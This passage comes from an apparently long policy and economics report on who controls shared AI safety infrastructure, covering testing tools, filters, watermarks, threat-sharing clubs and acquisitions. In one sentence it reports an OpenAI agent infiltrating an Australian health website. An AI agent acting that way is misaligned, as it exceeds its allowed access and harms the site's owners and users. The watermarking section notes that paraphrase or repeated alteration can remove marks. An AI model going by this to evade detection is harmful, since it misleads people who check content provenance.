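The February policy that removed the pledge to pause also committed Anthropic to publishing more. The company must release a Risk Report every three to six months that covers the dangers it considered, its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. It may remove trade secrets and details of how it trains its models. Anthropic only has to get an outside review when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk. The reviewers get a nearly complete version and may criticise what Anthropic removed, but they may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Other developers can learn from these reports which dangers Anthropic worries about and how it tests for them, but probably not enough to reproduce its best safeguards.

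Companies can also hold back access to their models. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British government's AI testing institute before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. For the previous two years, Anthropic and most other leading developers had voluntarily given the institute pre-release access.

Developers are also slow to share news of their own failures. The OpenAI agent infiltrated the Australian health website in June 2026, but Australia's prime minister disclosed it only on 23 September, so other developers had no public warning for three months.

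Companies seem more willing to trade safety work than to give it away. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models for weaknesses, with each promising not to keep the other's data. The agreement would cover only models already on sale, so each company would be letting its rival test something the rival could probably buy anyway. Elon Musk has proposed that developers test one another's models before release, which would require much more of them.

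### What private ownership cost in genetics

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams found a way to measure what other researchers lose when a company restricts access to what it knows. She studied the race to sequence the human genome, or work out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project required its laboratories to post their data online within a day. A private firm, Celera, released a draft in 2001 but attached conditions to its data on genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for it, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions lasted two years at most, because by 2003 the public project had sequenced the same genes and released the data.

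Williams compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted some medically important genes first, which left Celera with less promising ones on average. After allowing for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and products by about 20 to 30%.

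She checked this in two other ways. First, she followed the same genes over time and found that research on a gene rose in the first year after the restrictions ended and stayed higher. Second, she compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. This comparison is fairer because earlier research on the genes did not predict which would become public first. The yearly number of papers soon evened out, but for years afterwards scientists knew less about the genes released later. The field seems to have lost about a year of progress to the extra year of restrictions and never made it up.

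Companies could have bought licences, but Williams suggests several reasons why they may not have. To negotiate, a company had to reveal its idea to Celera, which made its own products and could have copied the idea. Celera usually settled the terms after the company had spent money on research, which left the company in a weak position to bargain. Even academics were unsure what the rules allowed. One told Williams she didn't know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

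These problems would probably be worse for safety methods, because the people who could best use a method often work for a direct competitor. Celera also let everyone see its data, whereas outsiders may not even know that a secret safety method exists, and no public project is expected to rediscover it within two years.

The 20 to 30% figure shouldn't be applied to AI safety work, because researchers can't substitute one gene for another, but a developer that can't get a rival's filter can often build a different one. More research on a gene is also nearly always welcome, whereas some people who study a safety method will be looking for ways around it.

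The result may not hold across all of genetics. A study of genetically engineered mice that Williams cites supports it, finding that citations rose by 20 to 40% after DuPont's restrictions ended. But Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research. So private ownership doesn't always hold others back, and the terms of access may matter more than who owns the knowledge. Williams also did not count the possible benefits of Celera's entry, which many observers credit with speeding up the public project. Some scientists may have moved to other genes, in which case the total loss was smaller than the result suggests.

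Williams suggests that a one-off payment might have served society better than Celera's restrictions. A government could have bought the rights and released the data. Buying and releasing a safety method in the same way would reward the inventor without keeping others out, although agreeing on a price would be hard.

### Which safety work will companies share?

A developer that publishes its safety work loses the value of whatever lead it gives up. If each month of lead is worth $2.5 million and publishing shortens the lead from ten months to four, the developer loses $15 million, so it will publish only if it expects to gain more than that in other ways. The table applies this reasoning to different kinds of safety work. The reasoning fits the cases above, but nobody has tested it systematically.

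| Kind of safety work | Will a developer share it unprompted? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research on risks common to all models | Usually | Credit for the researchers, and little profit from secrecy |
| Safety policies and risk assessments | Yes, with parts removed | Reputation, and influence over rules |
| Tools that lead users to a paid product | Yes, while keeping charge of the main version | Profit from the product |
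| Methods that make a product noticeably more reliable | Not until rivals have caught up | Customers pay for the difference |
| Training details that also reveal how to build a more capable model | No | Rivals would gain too much |
| Records of the developer's own failures | Seldom, or late | Embarrassment and legal risk |

Private incentives and the public interest conflict most over records of failures. These records are easy to share and could help every other developer, but the company that shares them takes all of the blame. A developer might agree to share them if others had to do the same, or if the law protected it from some of the consequences.

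Customers pay little extra for safeguards against catastrophic misuse, so a developer loses little by sharing how they work, unless the details would help attackers. But for the same reason, it has little commercial incentive to develop them.

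## Which parts of AI safety are shared today, and who controls them?

Developers already share testing software, content filters, warnings about attacks and draft standards. Most of the software is free to copy, but usually a small group decides what goes into the next version. Users can't copy some of the most valuable parts, such as secret test questions or the keys for detecting a watermark.

### Who could change Inspect tomorrow?

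Inspect is a program for testing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, released Inspect's code in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three parts, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site: a dataset of questions and target answers, a solver that puts the questions to the model, and a scorer that marks the replies. This structure lets researchers run the same test on models from different companies.

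More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". If Apollo ever had to stop using Inspect, it would need roughly that long to replace them.

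According to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the main copy of Inspect's code is in the British government's account on GitHub, a code-hosting site. People with editing rights there decide which proposed changes to accept. But users normally install Inspect from PyPI, the standard download site for Python software, which has separate publishing rights. PyPI lists the package under JJ Allaire's account. Allaire led the project as a government engineer, according to OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024), and has since founded Meridian Labs, a non-profit that develops AI testing tools. Socket, a software security company, lists two maintainers for the package.

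It seems that two people could publish a new version of Inspect at any time. PyPI offers a safeguard called Trusted Publishing, which lets a project release directly from its code repository without anyone holding a long-lived password. At least one recent version of Inspect, 0.3.229, did not use it. In principle, someone with upload rights could publish a version that differed from the public code, and everyone who installed the latest version would get it. There is no sign that this has happened. Users can protect themselves by installing a specific version, because PyPI doesn't let anyone replace the files of an existing release.

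If the Institute took Inspect in a direction that its users disliked, they could develop their own version. The version of 26 September 2026 has the MIT licence (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, 2026), which lets anyone copy, modify and distribute the program, as the open-source news site It's FOSS noted when Inspect came out. The Institute could put a later version under stricter terms, but existing copies would stay free, as with Promptfoo.

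The easiest response would be to stay on the old version, which works until AI companies change how their models receive requests. Users could also write an extension without anyone's permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* lists many by outside groups, including a tool from the research laboratory Transluce for searching records of what AI agents did. If neither was enough, users could start a fork. They would also have to copy the web interface, which has its own repository, choose a new name on PyPI and persuade extension developers to support the fork. Ecosyste.ms counted 286 forks in 2025, but GitHub calls any personal copy a fork, so this doesn't mean that 286 groups are ready to take over.

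A fork also needs people to maintain it, and it can be hard to find the money to pay them. Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, maintains Inspect Evals, a companion library of ready-made tests, under contract to the Institute. In 2025 it asked for enough money for three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. It appealed for $50,000 to cover three months. Two AI safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, gave $30,000 of that from funds they could allocate, and both said a larger funder should take over. At the time, the British and American governments' testing bodies were both using the library. Anyone could have copied it for free, but they would still have needed people to fix its bugs.

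Inspect is therefore fairly safe from capture by an AI company, though it relies on a few people. Allaire's PyPI account also lists packages for Petri, a set of tests for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic launched Petri in 2025 and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, so that people at other companies would trust the results. This ended Anthropic's control over Petri, but some of the same people now control both Inspect and Petri, two of the field's main testing tools.

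### Filters that users can keep

Users of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, can keep their own copy of the model, which Perspective's users couldn't do. A user writes a policy, such as a forum's rules on harassment, and gives it to the model with the text to check. The model decides whether the text breaks the policy and explains why. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts this with filters such as Meta's Llama Guard, which come with a built-in definition of what is unsafe.

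A user who keeps the downloaded file has a fixed version, and the written policy states what the filter is supposed to measure, neither of which Perspective offered. But the model may not follow the policy accurately. The larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's own test with several policies at once, slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

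OpenAI released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows copying and modification, and added its own usage policy. Users can retrain their copies, but only OpenAI decides whether to release a better official version. OpenAI has also published example policies for protecting teenagers, but says they do not reflect all of its internal policies or safeguards. Other companies can therefore use the models without knowing exactly how OpenAI protects its own products.

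OpenAI developed the models with feedback from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that maintains free software for moderating online platforms. Its program Coop sends doubtful posts to human moderators and records their decisions. Another, Osprey, applies a platform's rules to events as they happen, for instance to catch a wave of spam accounts. Both began as private products. According to Columbia SIPA, ROOST bought the technology behind Coop from a start-up called Cove and helped Discord, a chat platform, make Osprey open source. In Coop's case, a non-profit bought a company's technology and opened it, which is the reverse of what happened to Promptfoo.

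ROOST started in 2025 with $27 million. Its GitHub page lists OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations as founding partners. ROOST now has a board of directors, and it promised in *Open by Design* to publish its plans and take feedback on them. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* points out that ROOST leaves the rules to each platform. This gives the founding partners less influence than they would have over a shared list of banned content. Platforms can run ROOST's Coop software on their own computers or pay an outside company to run it for them. If ROOST closed, they would keep the software but need someone else to repair it.

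### Tests and standards

MLCommons keeps the official test prompts for its safety benchmark, AILuminate, secret so that developers can't train their models on them. The first full version, from December 2024, had about 24,000 prompts on twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. MLCommons held back half of the prompts for official tests. Software judges a model's answers, and the model gets one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". The middle grade, "Good", means that the model gives roughly as many unsafe answers as a set of reference models.

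Because the grades are relative, whoever chooses the reference models can raise or lower every other model's grade. The test versions are numbered, so people can at least tell which one a grade came from. Anyone can download the testing software and a sample of the prompts, but a developer has to go through MLCommons to get an official grade. Keeping the remaining prompts secret therefore also makes MLCommons hard to replace.

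The Appia Foundation is trying to standardise the evidence that an AI system meets its legal and contractual obligations. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many of the largest open-source projects, announced it on 17 June with thirteen founding members. They include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard, but not Anthropic or Meta. Appia plans to turn general standards, such as those from ISO, into criteria that an assessor can check a system against.

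The Appia foundation's main idea for saving work is "evidence pass-through". Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company makes the language model, another adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's systems, and the HR department configures it. The model's maker would show once that its part met the criteria, and the other three could rely on that evidence. If each demonstration cost $100,000 and fifty employers' tools used the model, they would together avoid up to $5 million of repeated work. But if the criteria missed a fault in the model, all fifty tools would have it.

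Clubic also objects that companies are writing rules they will have to follow. It answers that Appia's legal host, the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation, guarantees shared intellectual property and open governance, with no single shareholder. This prevents one company from owning Appia, but a few companies could still dominate it. The Joint Development Foundation explains in a guide for new projects that each project has its own charter with the legal terms for its steering committee, so projects under the same host can divide power quite differently.

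The Appia Foundation says that its members write the specifications in working groups open to all members, and that anyone may use the results for free. It lists steering, general and contributor memberships, but its invitation to new members mentions only the last two. The Steering Committee will decide whether Appia develops or owns certification schemes, which could matter more than the wording of any one specification. Appia plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, but had not yet formed it when it published this description.

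Appia has no legal authority, and meeting its specifications does not by itself make a company compliant with any law. Companies can also join after the launch, as the security company OPAQUE (2026) did in July. But when they join matters. Nemko Digital (2026), a founding member that tests and certifies products, described a plan to release detailed specifications as early as August. It told readers that what members wrote in the coming months would shape AI conformity for years.

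### Information and models for members only

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse models, and worrying capabilities. For example, if one member discovers a way to make models ignore their safety training, it can warn the others before attackers try the method on their models.

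These warnings are a club good, and secrecy helps keep them from attackers. But a small company outside the Forum can't use this channel to share its own warnings or receive those of members. The companies that pay for the Forum also run it. A company that left would keep what it had learned but get no new warnings, and the old ones might be of little use within a year or so.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme shares more powerful tools, including models that find flaws in software. These models can help software owners fix the flaws or help criminals exploit them, so OpenAI restricts what the public can do with its strongest cyber models and gives selected defenders wider access. Daybreak is therefore a club good whose members OpenAI chooses.

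Suppose two firms supply software to hospitals and only one becomes a member with access to the model. That firm finds and repairs 40 flaws in a month. Its competitor has to search with weaker tools, so the competitor's hospitals stay exposed for longer, even though they had no say in who became a member. But if the first firm repairs a flaw in open-source code that both firms use, everyone who installs the update is safer. Some of what members produce with the model is therefore a public good. The public may benefit most if the members are people who maintain widely used free software, though they are seldom the best customers.

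Restricting access is probably right while the models are this dangerous, but that doesn't mean the developer has to choose the members alone. OpenAI knows the most about what its model can do, but it also sells to some of the applicants and may compete with others. Members keep the repairs they have made, but the model stays on OpenAI's computers, so they lose it if OpenAI ends their access.

### Two ways to mark AI-made content

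If people could tell which pictures, recordings and texts came from an AI system, they would be harder to fool with a faked video of a politician. A mark that identifies AI output works best when many companies use it and anyone can check it. The two best-known systems, C2PA and SynthID, differ a lot in who can check their marks.

C2PA takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It attaches a signed record to a file:

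1. The camera or AI program writes a record of how it made the file, for example "generated by an AI model".
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and puts this in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key. A certificate links the key to the company.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

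Anyone can do the last step with free software, without asking the company that made the file. An editing program can add a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file carries its history. The main weakness is that the record is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites strip it from uploaded pictures, so a missing record doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake. The signature proves only who made the statement, and the statement may be false.

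SynthID, from Google DeepMind, hides a watermark in the content itself. For pictures, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels and another learns to recognise them, even after some cropping or compression. For text, the watermark is in the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word, or piece of a word, from several likely candidates. SynthID uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score that looks random, then favours those with high scores.

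A simplified version shows why a detector can find the pattern. Each candidate word scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. The program draws two different candidates and keeps the one with the higher score. Both score 0 a quarter of the time, so the chosen word scores 1 with probability 3/4. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would score 1, give or take 7. In 200 watermarked words, about 150 would. Someone with the key can easily detect the difference, while the text looks normal to everyone else. The real method repeats this selection over several rounds. It works less well on short texts or where only one next word makes sense, and a thorough paraphrase can remove the mark.

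Google published its code for watermarking text in 2024, so other developers can use the method with their own keys. They can't detect Google's marks without Google's keys. For pictures, Google has kept the detector on its own computers and lets people check files through its Gemini app. It has good reason not to share the detector, because a forger with a copy could keep altering a picture until the mark disappeared. But outsiders have to trust Google's result, and Google can change or withdraw the service.

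C2PA has spread further among rival companies than SynthID. Adobe, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Sony have joined its steering committee, and so has OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Camera makers such as Leica and Nikon have built it into some of their cameras. SynthID began as a Google product, but Nvidia announced in 2025 that it would use it to mark video from its Cosmos models. Companies can use both systems, as Google does. C2PA's main weakness is that its records can be stripped out, but it makes up for this by allowing a watermark to point to a stored copy.

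C2PA's point of control is its list of trusted certificate issuers. Anyone can write software that follows the standard, but if a signer's certificate doesn't trace back to an issuer on the list, other people's software may show a warning or no endorsement. The coalition's members control the list together, while Google alone controls the keys to its own watermarks.

### Open code and open decisions

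| Shared system | Licence or terms | Legal owner or host | Main funders | Who decides on changes | Can users leave with a working copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | MIT | UK government | UK taxpayers | The Institute and a few maintainers | Yes |
| Coop and Osprey | Open source (Apache 2.0 for Osprey) | ROOST | Technology companies, foundations and Eric Schmidt | ROOST, with public feedback | Yes |
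| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes |
| AILuminate | Open software and sample prompts; secret official prompts | MLCommons | Member organisations | MLCommons and its working group | Only of the open parts |
| Frontier Model Forum warnings | Agreement between members | Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | No, only past warnings |
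| Appia specifications | Free to use | Joint Development Foundation | Member organisations | Members, under a steering committee | Yes, of the published text |
| C2PA | Open standard | Joint Development Foundation | Member organisations | Members, under a steering committee | Yes, but not of the trusted list's authority |
| SynthID | Open code for text; Google's own terms for the rest | Google | Google | Google | Only for text, with new keys |
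| Daybreak | Access on OpenAI's terms | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |

Open code and open decision-making don't always go together. Users of gpt-oss-safeguard can copy the whole model but have no vote on the next one, while the Frontier Model Forum gives its members a say in how it is run but gives outsiders nothing to copy. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people who are badly served by an organisation can either leave or complain and try to change it. Open code makes it easier to leave, while a committee seat makes it easier to change things from within. Being able to leave is probably worth more to a small developer, because it can't send staff to every working group.

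Leaving with a copy works well for software that is useful on its own. A hospital that copies Coop can moderate its patient forum even if nobody else uses that copy. Leaving works badly when a system's value depends on recognition by others. A developer could write its own safety test, but customers would still ask for its AILuminate grade. Having a vote on how grades, trusted lists and certificates are run therefore matters more than being able to copy them.

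No single company runs most of the systems in the table. OpenAI owns two, Google owns one, and both are members or founding partners of four others. Neither can dictate terms in those four, since other members can outvote them, but the same two companies help shape the filters, threat warnings, marks and standards. A smaller competitor that disliked a decision in one of these bodies would find many of the same people if it turned to another.

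## How does a shared system come under one company's control?

A company can gain control of a shared system without breaking any agreement, because users who would like to leave may not want to leave unless others do too. It can also gain control more directly, such as by owning the computers the system runs on or buying the organisation behind it.

### Why nobody wants to leave first

Suppose ten developers use the same safety benchmark. Each gets a benefit of 10 from the benchmark's quality, plus 1 for each other developer using it, because a score is more useful when there are more scores to compare it with. Each developer's total benefit is therefore 19. A rival benchmark has a quality of 13. A developer that switches alone gains 3 in quality but loses the 9 that came from the other users, so its benefit falls to 13. Nobody switches, although all ten would get 22 if they switched together.

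The table shows how the choice changes for the next developer as others move.

| Developers already using the rival | Benefit from staying | Benefit from moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 13 |
| 1 | 18 | 14 |
| 2 | 17 | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 9 | 10 | 22 |

Once four have moved, the fifth is better off following, and so is everyone after that. This movement of nearly all users to one system is called tipping. The example simplifies two economic models from 1985, one by Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, the other by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*.

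The owner of the old benchmark could charge each developer up to 6, or let the benchmark's quality fall by 6, before any developer would gain by leaving on its own.

A rich rival can also pay developers to start the move. The first developer loses 6 by moving, the second loses 4 and the third loses 2, so a total of slightly more than 12 would bring over the first four, and the rest would follow without payment. The ten developers together gain 30 from the move, and the new owner can later charge them for some of that gain. This is one reason to be a little wary when a large company offers a shared safety tool for free.

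Farrell and Saloner showed that users don't always get stuck with an old system. If they decide in turn, and each knows that the others would also prefer the new system, the first can switch and count on the rest to follow. Users can get stuck when they are unsure what the others want. Ten large developers could probably find this out in one meeting, but thousands of researchers who use the same benchmark can't.

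### When a market doesn't tip

Tipping depends on how much users care about each other's choices. If each of the other members were worth 0.2 to a developer instead of 1, a developer that moved alone would lose 1.8 and gain 3, so it would move. Forums that leave Perspective are close to this case, while researchers who compare its scores are closer to the original one.

Users can also run both systems. A developer that added the rival benchmark would get the better quality and keep its old comparisons, so adding it makes sense if the extra cost is below 3. Once all ten developers run both, they can drop the old benchmark.

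If a score on one system converts reliably into a score on the other, a developer can switch alone and lose nothing. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large existing networks tend to oppose this kind of compatibility. In the example, compatibility would cost the old benchmark's owner the whole 6 it could otherwise charge.

Finally, users may want different things. A developer that finds the rival better by 10 rather than 3 will switch even if others don't, so the market may stay split.

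### The data loop

A hosted filter can gain an advantage even if its users don't care who else uses it. The operator sees attacks on all of its customers and can use them to improve the filter. The better filter attracts more customers, who bring in more attacks. Users who run a filter on their own computers don't contribute to this cycle. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that when many separate organisations run open models, useful data from queries and feedback can remain isolated within each one.

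Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, thinks Promptfoo has such a loop. It argues that Promptfoo learns about new kinds of failure from its many users faster than any internal research team could find them, then adds the new attacks to everyone's tests. This is plausible, but Sacra is arguing for why the business should last, and no measurement backs up the claim.

The clearest advantage of a filter with more traffic is that it receives examples of new attacks sooner. If a new attack appears in one request in a million, a filter that handles 10 million requests a day will receive about ten examples on the first day, while one that handles 100,000 will take about ten days to receive its first.

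The advantage in accuracy probably shrinks as the data grow. In many statistical problems, halving the error that comes from having too few examples takes four times as much data. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), the economist Patrick Bajari and colleagues found that a longer sales history improved Amazon's sales forecast for a product, though by less and less, and that data on more products in the same category hardly helped. This result may not carry over fully to safety filters because attackers, unlike shoppers, are trying to fool the system. They change their methods, which makes old data less useful and a steady supply of new data more valuable.

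Perspective, a closer comparison, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues. In real-world tests of hate speech detection, it did better than academic models but still performed very poorly. Requests don't include the correct score, so somebody has to label examples before the filter can learn from them. The data loop therefore seems more likely to help an operator respond to new attacks sooner than to give it a lead that competitors can't close.

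### Owning the servers

Promptfoo's users can copy the program, but some of what it does depends on the company's servers. By default, those servers write the attacks and grade the answers. They receive the attacks, the application's replies and a description of the application, according to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*. Users can give much of this work to another model, but some tests run only on Promptfoo's servers, including those for harmful content and bias and those for medical and financial applications.

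The company also limits how many attacks users of the free program can run. According to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, the limit applies even to people who supply their own model. Developers of an independent fork could presumably remove the limit, but they would have to write their own versions of the hosted tests. Promptfoo can therefore exclude people from part of the program even though its code is free.

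Promptfoo's developers introduced this dependence about eighteen months before OpenAI announced the purchase. They added remote execution of attack strategies in September 2024, according to the record of changes on GitHub (2024). Running difficult tests on a central server is convenient for users who don't have a suitable model. Organisations that can't send data outside can buy a version that runs entirely on their own network.

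### Patents and complements

A patent can give a company control over a system that it neither runs nor owns. Suppose two filtering methods are equally good, and ten developers are about to base a common standard on one of them. If the developers know that a company holds a patent on that method, the company can't charge them anything, because they would choose the other. But if the patent comes to light after all ten have adopted the standard, a developer that left on its own would lose the 9 it gets from the other members, so the patent's owner could charge each developer up to 9.

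Open-source licences differ in how well they protect users against patent claims. Apache 2.0, which covers gpt-oss-safeguard, includes permission to use patents held by the code's contributors. The MIT licence, which covers Inspect and Promptfoo, doesn't mention patents. Neither licence can stop a claim by an outsider. Companies have fought over patents on shared standards elsewhere in computing, but AI safety doesn't seem to have had a major case yet.

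A system that anyone may copy can still depend on a complement (a product needed to use it) that one company sells. An open-weight filter needs chips to run on, and Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, writes that the French competition authority was concerned about the industry's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. American officials were concerned that Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips. These concerns were not specifically about safety tools, but a company that has to run a filter on every message needs chips for as long as it uses the filter.

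Tan and colleagues compare this problem to a library where all the books are free, but there are so many that readers have to hire a private guide to find one. The guide can't stop anyone from owning the books, but still controls much of how they are used.

### A change of licence

If the owner of a free system releases later versions under stricter terms, users can keep their old copies but no longer get the owner's fixes. This is worse for a testing tool than for most software, because a testing tool that isn't updated will miss new attacks.

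Some licences give users weaker rights even to the copies they already have. Tan and colleagues note that the licence for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, is restrictive and explicitly revocable. Meta can also add restrictions to later models or stop releasing them.

Many people use Llama under a licence that Meta could revoke, though Tan and colleagues present revocation as a risk rather than something Meta has done. In May 2025, people downloaded one Llama model from the sharing site Hugging Face about 6 million times a month. OLMo 2, a more open model of similar size, had 29,000 downloads. Much of that gap probably comes from Llama's quality and fame, but a licence that can't be revoked doesn't seem to be enough to attract users.

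### Buying the organisation

Buying an organisation gives the buyer its staff, servers and name, and the right to decide what goes into the next version. This can be cheap even when many people depend on the system, because the organisation may be small. Promptfoo had 23 employees when Webster and D'Angelo announced its sale in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. They wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used the program, 130,000 of them each month, and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, relied on it. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* put the last figure at only about 30 companies, which is still a lot for a supplier with 23 employees.

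The deal has since gone through, and users have kept nearly everything. According to its project page, Promptfoo is still under the MIT licence, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use the tool. Its instructions still explain how to grade results with an Anthropic model.

Promptfoo's previous owner did not sell an AI model of its own, but OpenAI does. A company that builds an application on Anthropic's Claude and tests it with Promptfoo's default settings now sends the attacks and the application's answers to servers run by a part of OpenAI. This data shows where a competitor's model fails. The simplest alternative Promptfoo suggests is to use an OpenAI account, which still involves OpenAI. Users can also choose another company's model or run one on their own computer, but not for the tests that need Promptfoo's servers. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has misused any of this data.

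OpenAI also has a reason to favour its paid products. According to OpenAI's *Red teaming*, the company offers large companies a managed service for the same kind of testing and points others to Promptfoo. If OpenAI put the best new tests only in the managed service, the free Promptfoo program could slowly fall behind with no change to its licence. Customers also need OpenAI's written permission to use the service to look for flaws in anyone else's code. This rule makes the service harder for criminals to misuse, but it also lets OpenAI decide who may use it to examine a competitor's software. These arrangements could cause harm, but so far nobody has shown that they have.

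### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main site where developers share open-weight models, including safety filters such as gpt-oss-safeguard. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The site has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models. The price is about 86 times revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*), which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. Nvidia must therefore expect either a lot of growth or a benefit to its other businesses.

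Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder and that developers would not need Nvidia's chips to use it. He did not say how the site would rank models in searches, what it would charge, or who could hold Nvidia to the promise. Ranking matters because a site with 3 million models can make one very hard to find without removing it. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so it would be ranking its own work against everyone else's. Huang also said Nvidia could help the site improve safety and model evaluation.

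Huang's successor may not keep his promise. Huang resigned as chief executive in November, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026), and people in the industry wondered whether his successor would share his enthusiasm for open models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the company would keep fighting for open-source AI. Lilly's *It's Official* (2026) recalls that he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, and he has called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. His views probably offer users some protection, but he will have less power to act on them once Nvidia owns Hugging Face.

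Nvidia does not expect to complete its purchase of Hugging Face until the first half of 2027, so Hugging Face's users have lost nothing so far. US Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia control a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They have also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. That purchase also worried some AI specialists, and Nvidia promised them continued access and support. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to action.

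If Nvidia later broke its promise, users would keep the model files they had already downloaded, and most developers could easily upload their models to a second site. Tipping toward a single site is weakest when developers can easily use more than one. But it would be harder to replace the links in research papers, the programs that fetch models from their Hugging Face addresses, and the habit of looking there first.

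### Depending on one funder

A company that pays for a shared system has a lot of control over it even if it never gives an order, because everyone knows it can stop paying. Generous funding can also discourage alternatives. Perspective was always free, so a competitor would have had to charge for something users could get for nothing, and researchers had little reason to build a substitute.

Hartmann and colleagues partly blame their own field. Researchers get less credit for maintaining a tool than for publishing new results, and grants usually run out long before the tool stops needing work. Hardly anyone therefore had a career reason to build an alternative to Perspective, so nobody had to block one.

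### Withdrawal

A company that closes a service gives up control of it, but much of the burden falls on the users, some of whom can't go without a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues point out that laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act give platforms duties that depend on someone being able to measure harmful content. A platform that loses one measuring tool therefore has to find another.

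When Perspective closes, its users will keep the scores they have saved and the training data that Jigsaw published. The archive by Hartmann and colleagues adds scores for 77 datasets, but it identifies the texts without including them. If a post is no longer online, a researcher may have its score but no way to read the post.

Users can also turn to Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and Google's choices will influence how people measure toxicity even after the company leaves. The developers also warn that Detoxify may be biased against vulnerable minorities. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, so speakers of many of the other languages will lose a free tool.

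Of the three cases, Perspective is the only one where control by a single company has clearly harmed users. The first harm came from the unannounced retraining. The second comes from the closure, after which nobody will be able to check an old score by running the text again. Hartmann and colleagues caution, though, that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. Other filters may have fewer known faults only because their owners disclose less.

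## What happened to shared technical systems in computing?

Most shared parts of AI safety are only a few years old, so nobody can tell yet how they will turn out. Older shared systems in computing have already gone through funding crises, licence changes and court cases. In some of them, one company gained a lot of power, while other systems struggled to find funding.

### Web certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to make sure that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site proves its identity with a certificate, a small file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key:

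1. The site's owner applies to a certificate issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the applicant controls the site's name, then signs a certificate with its own key.
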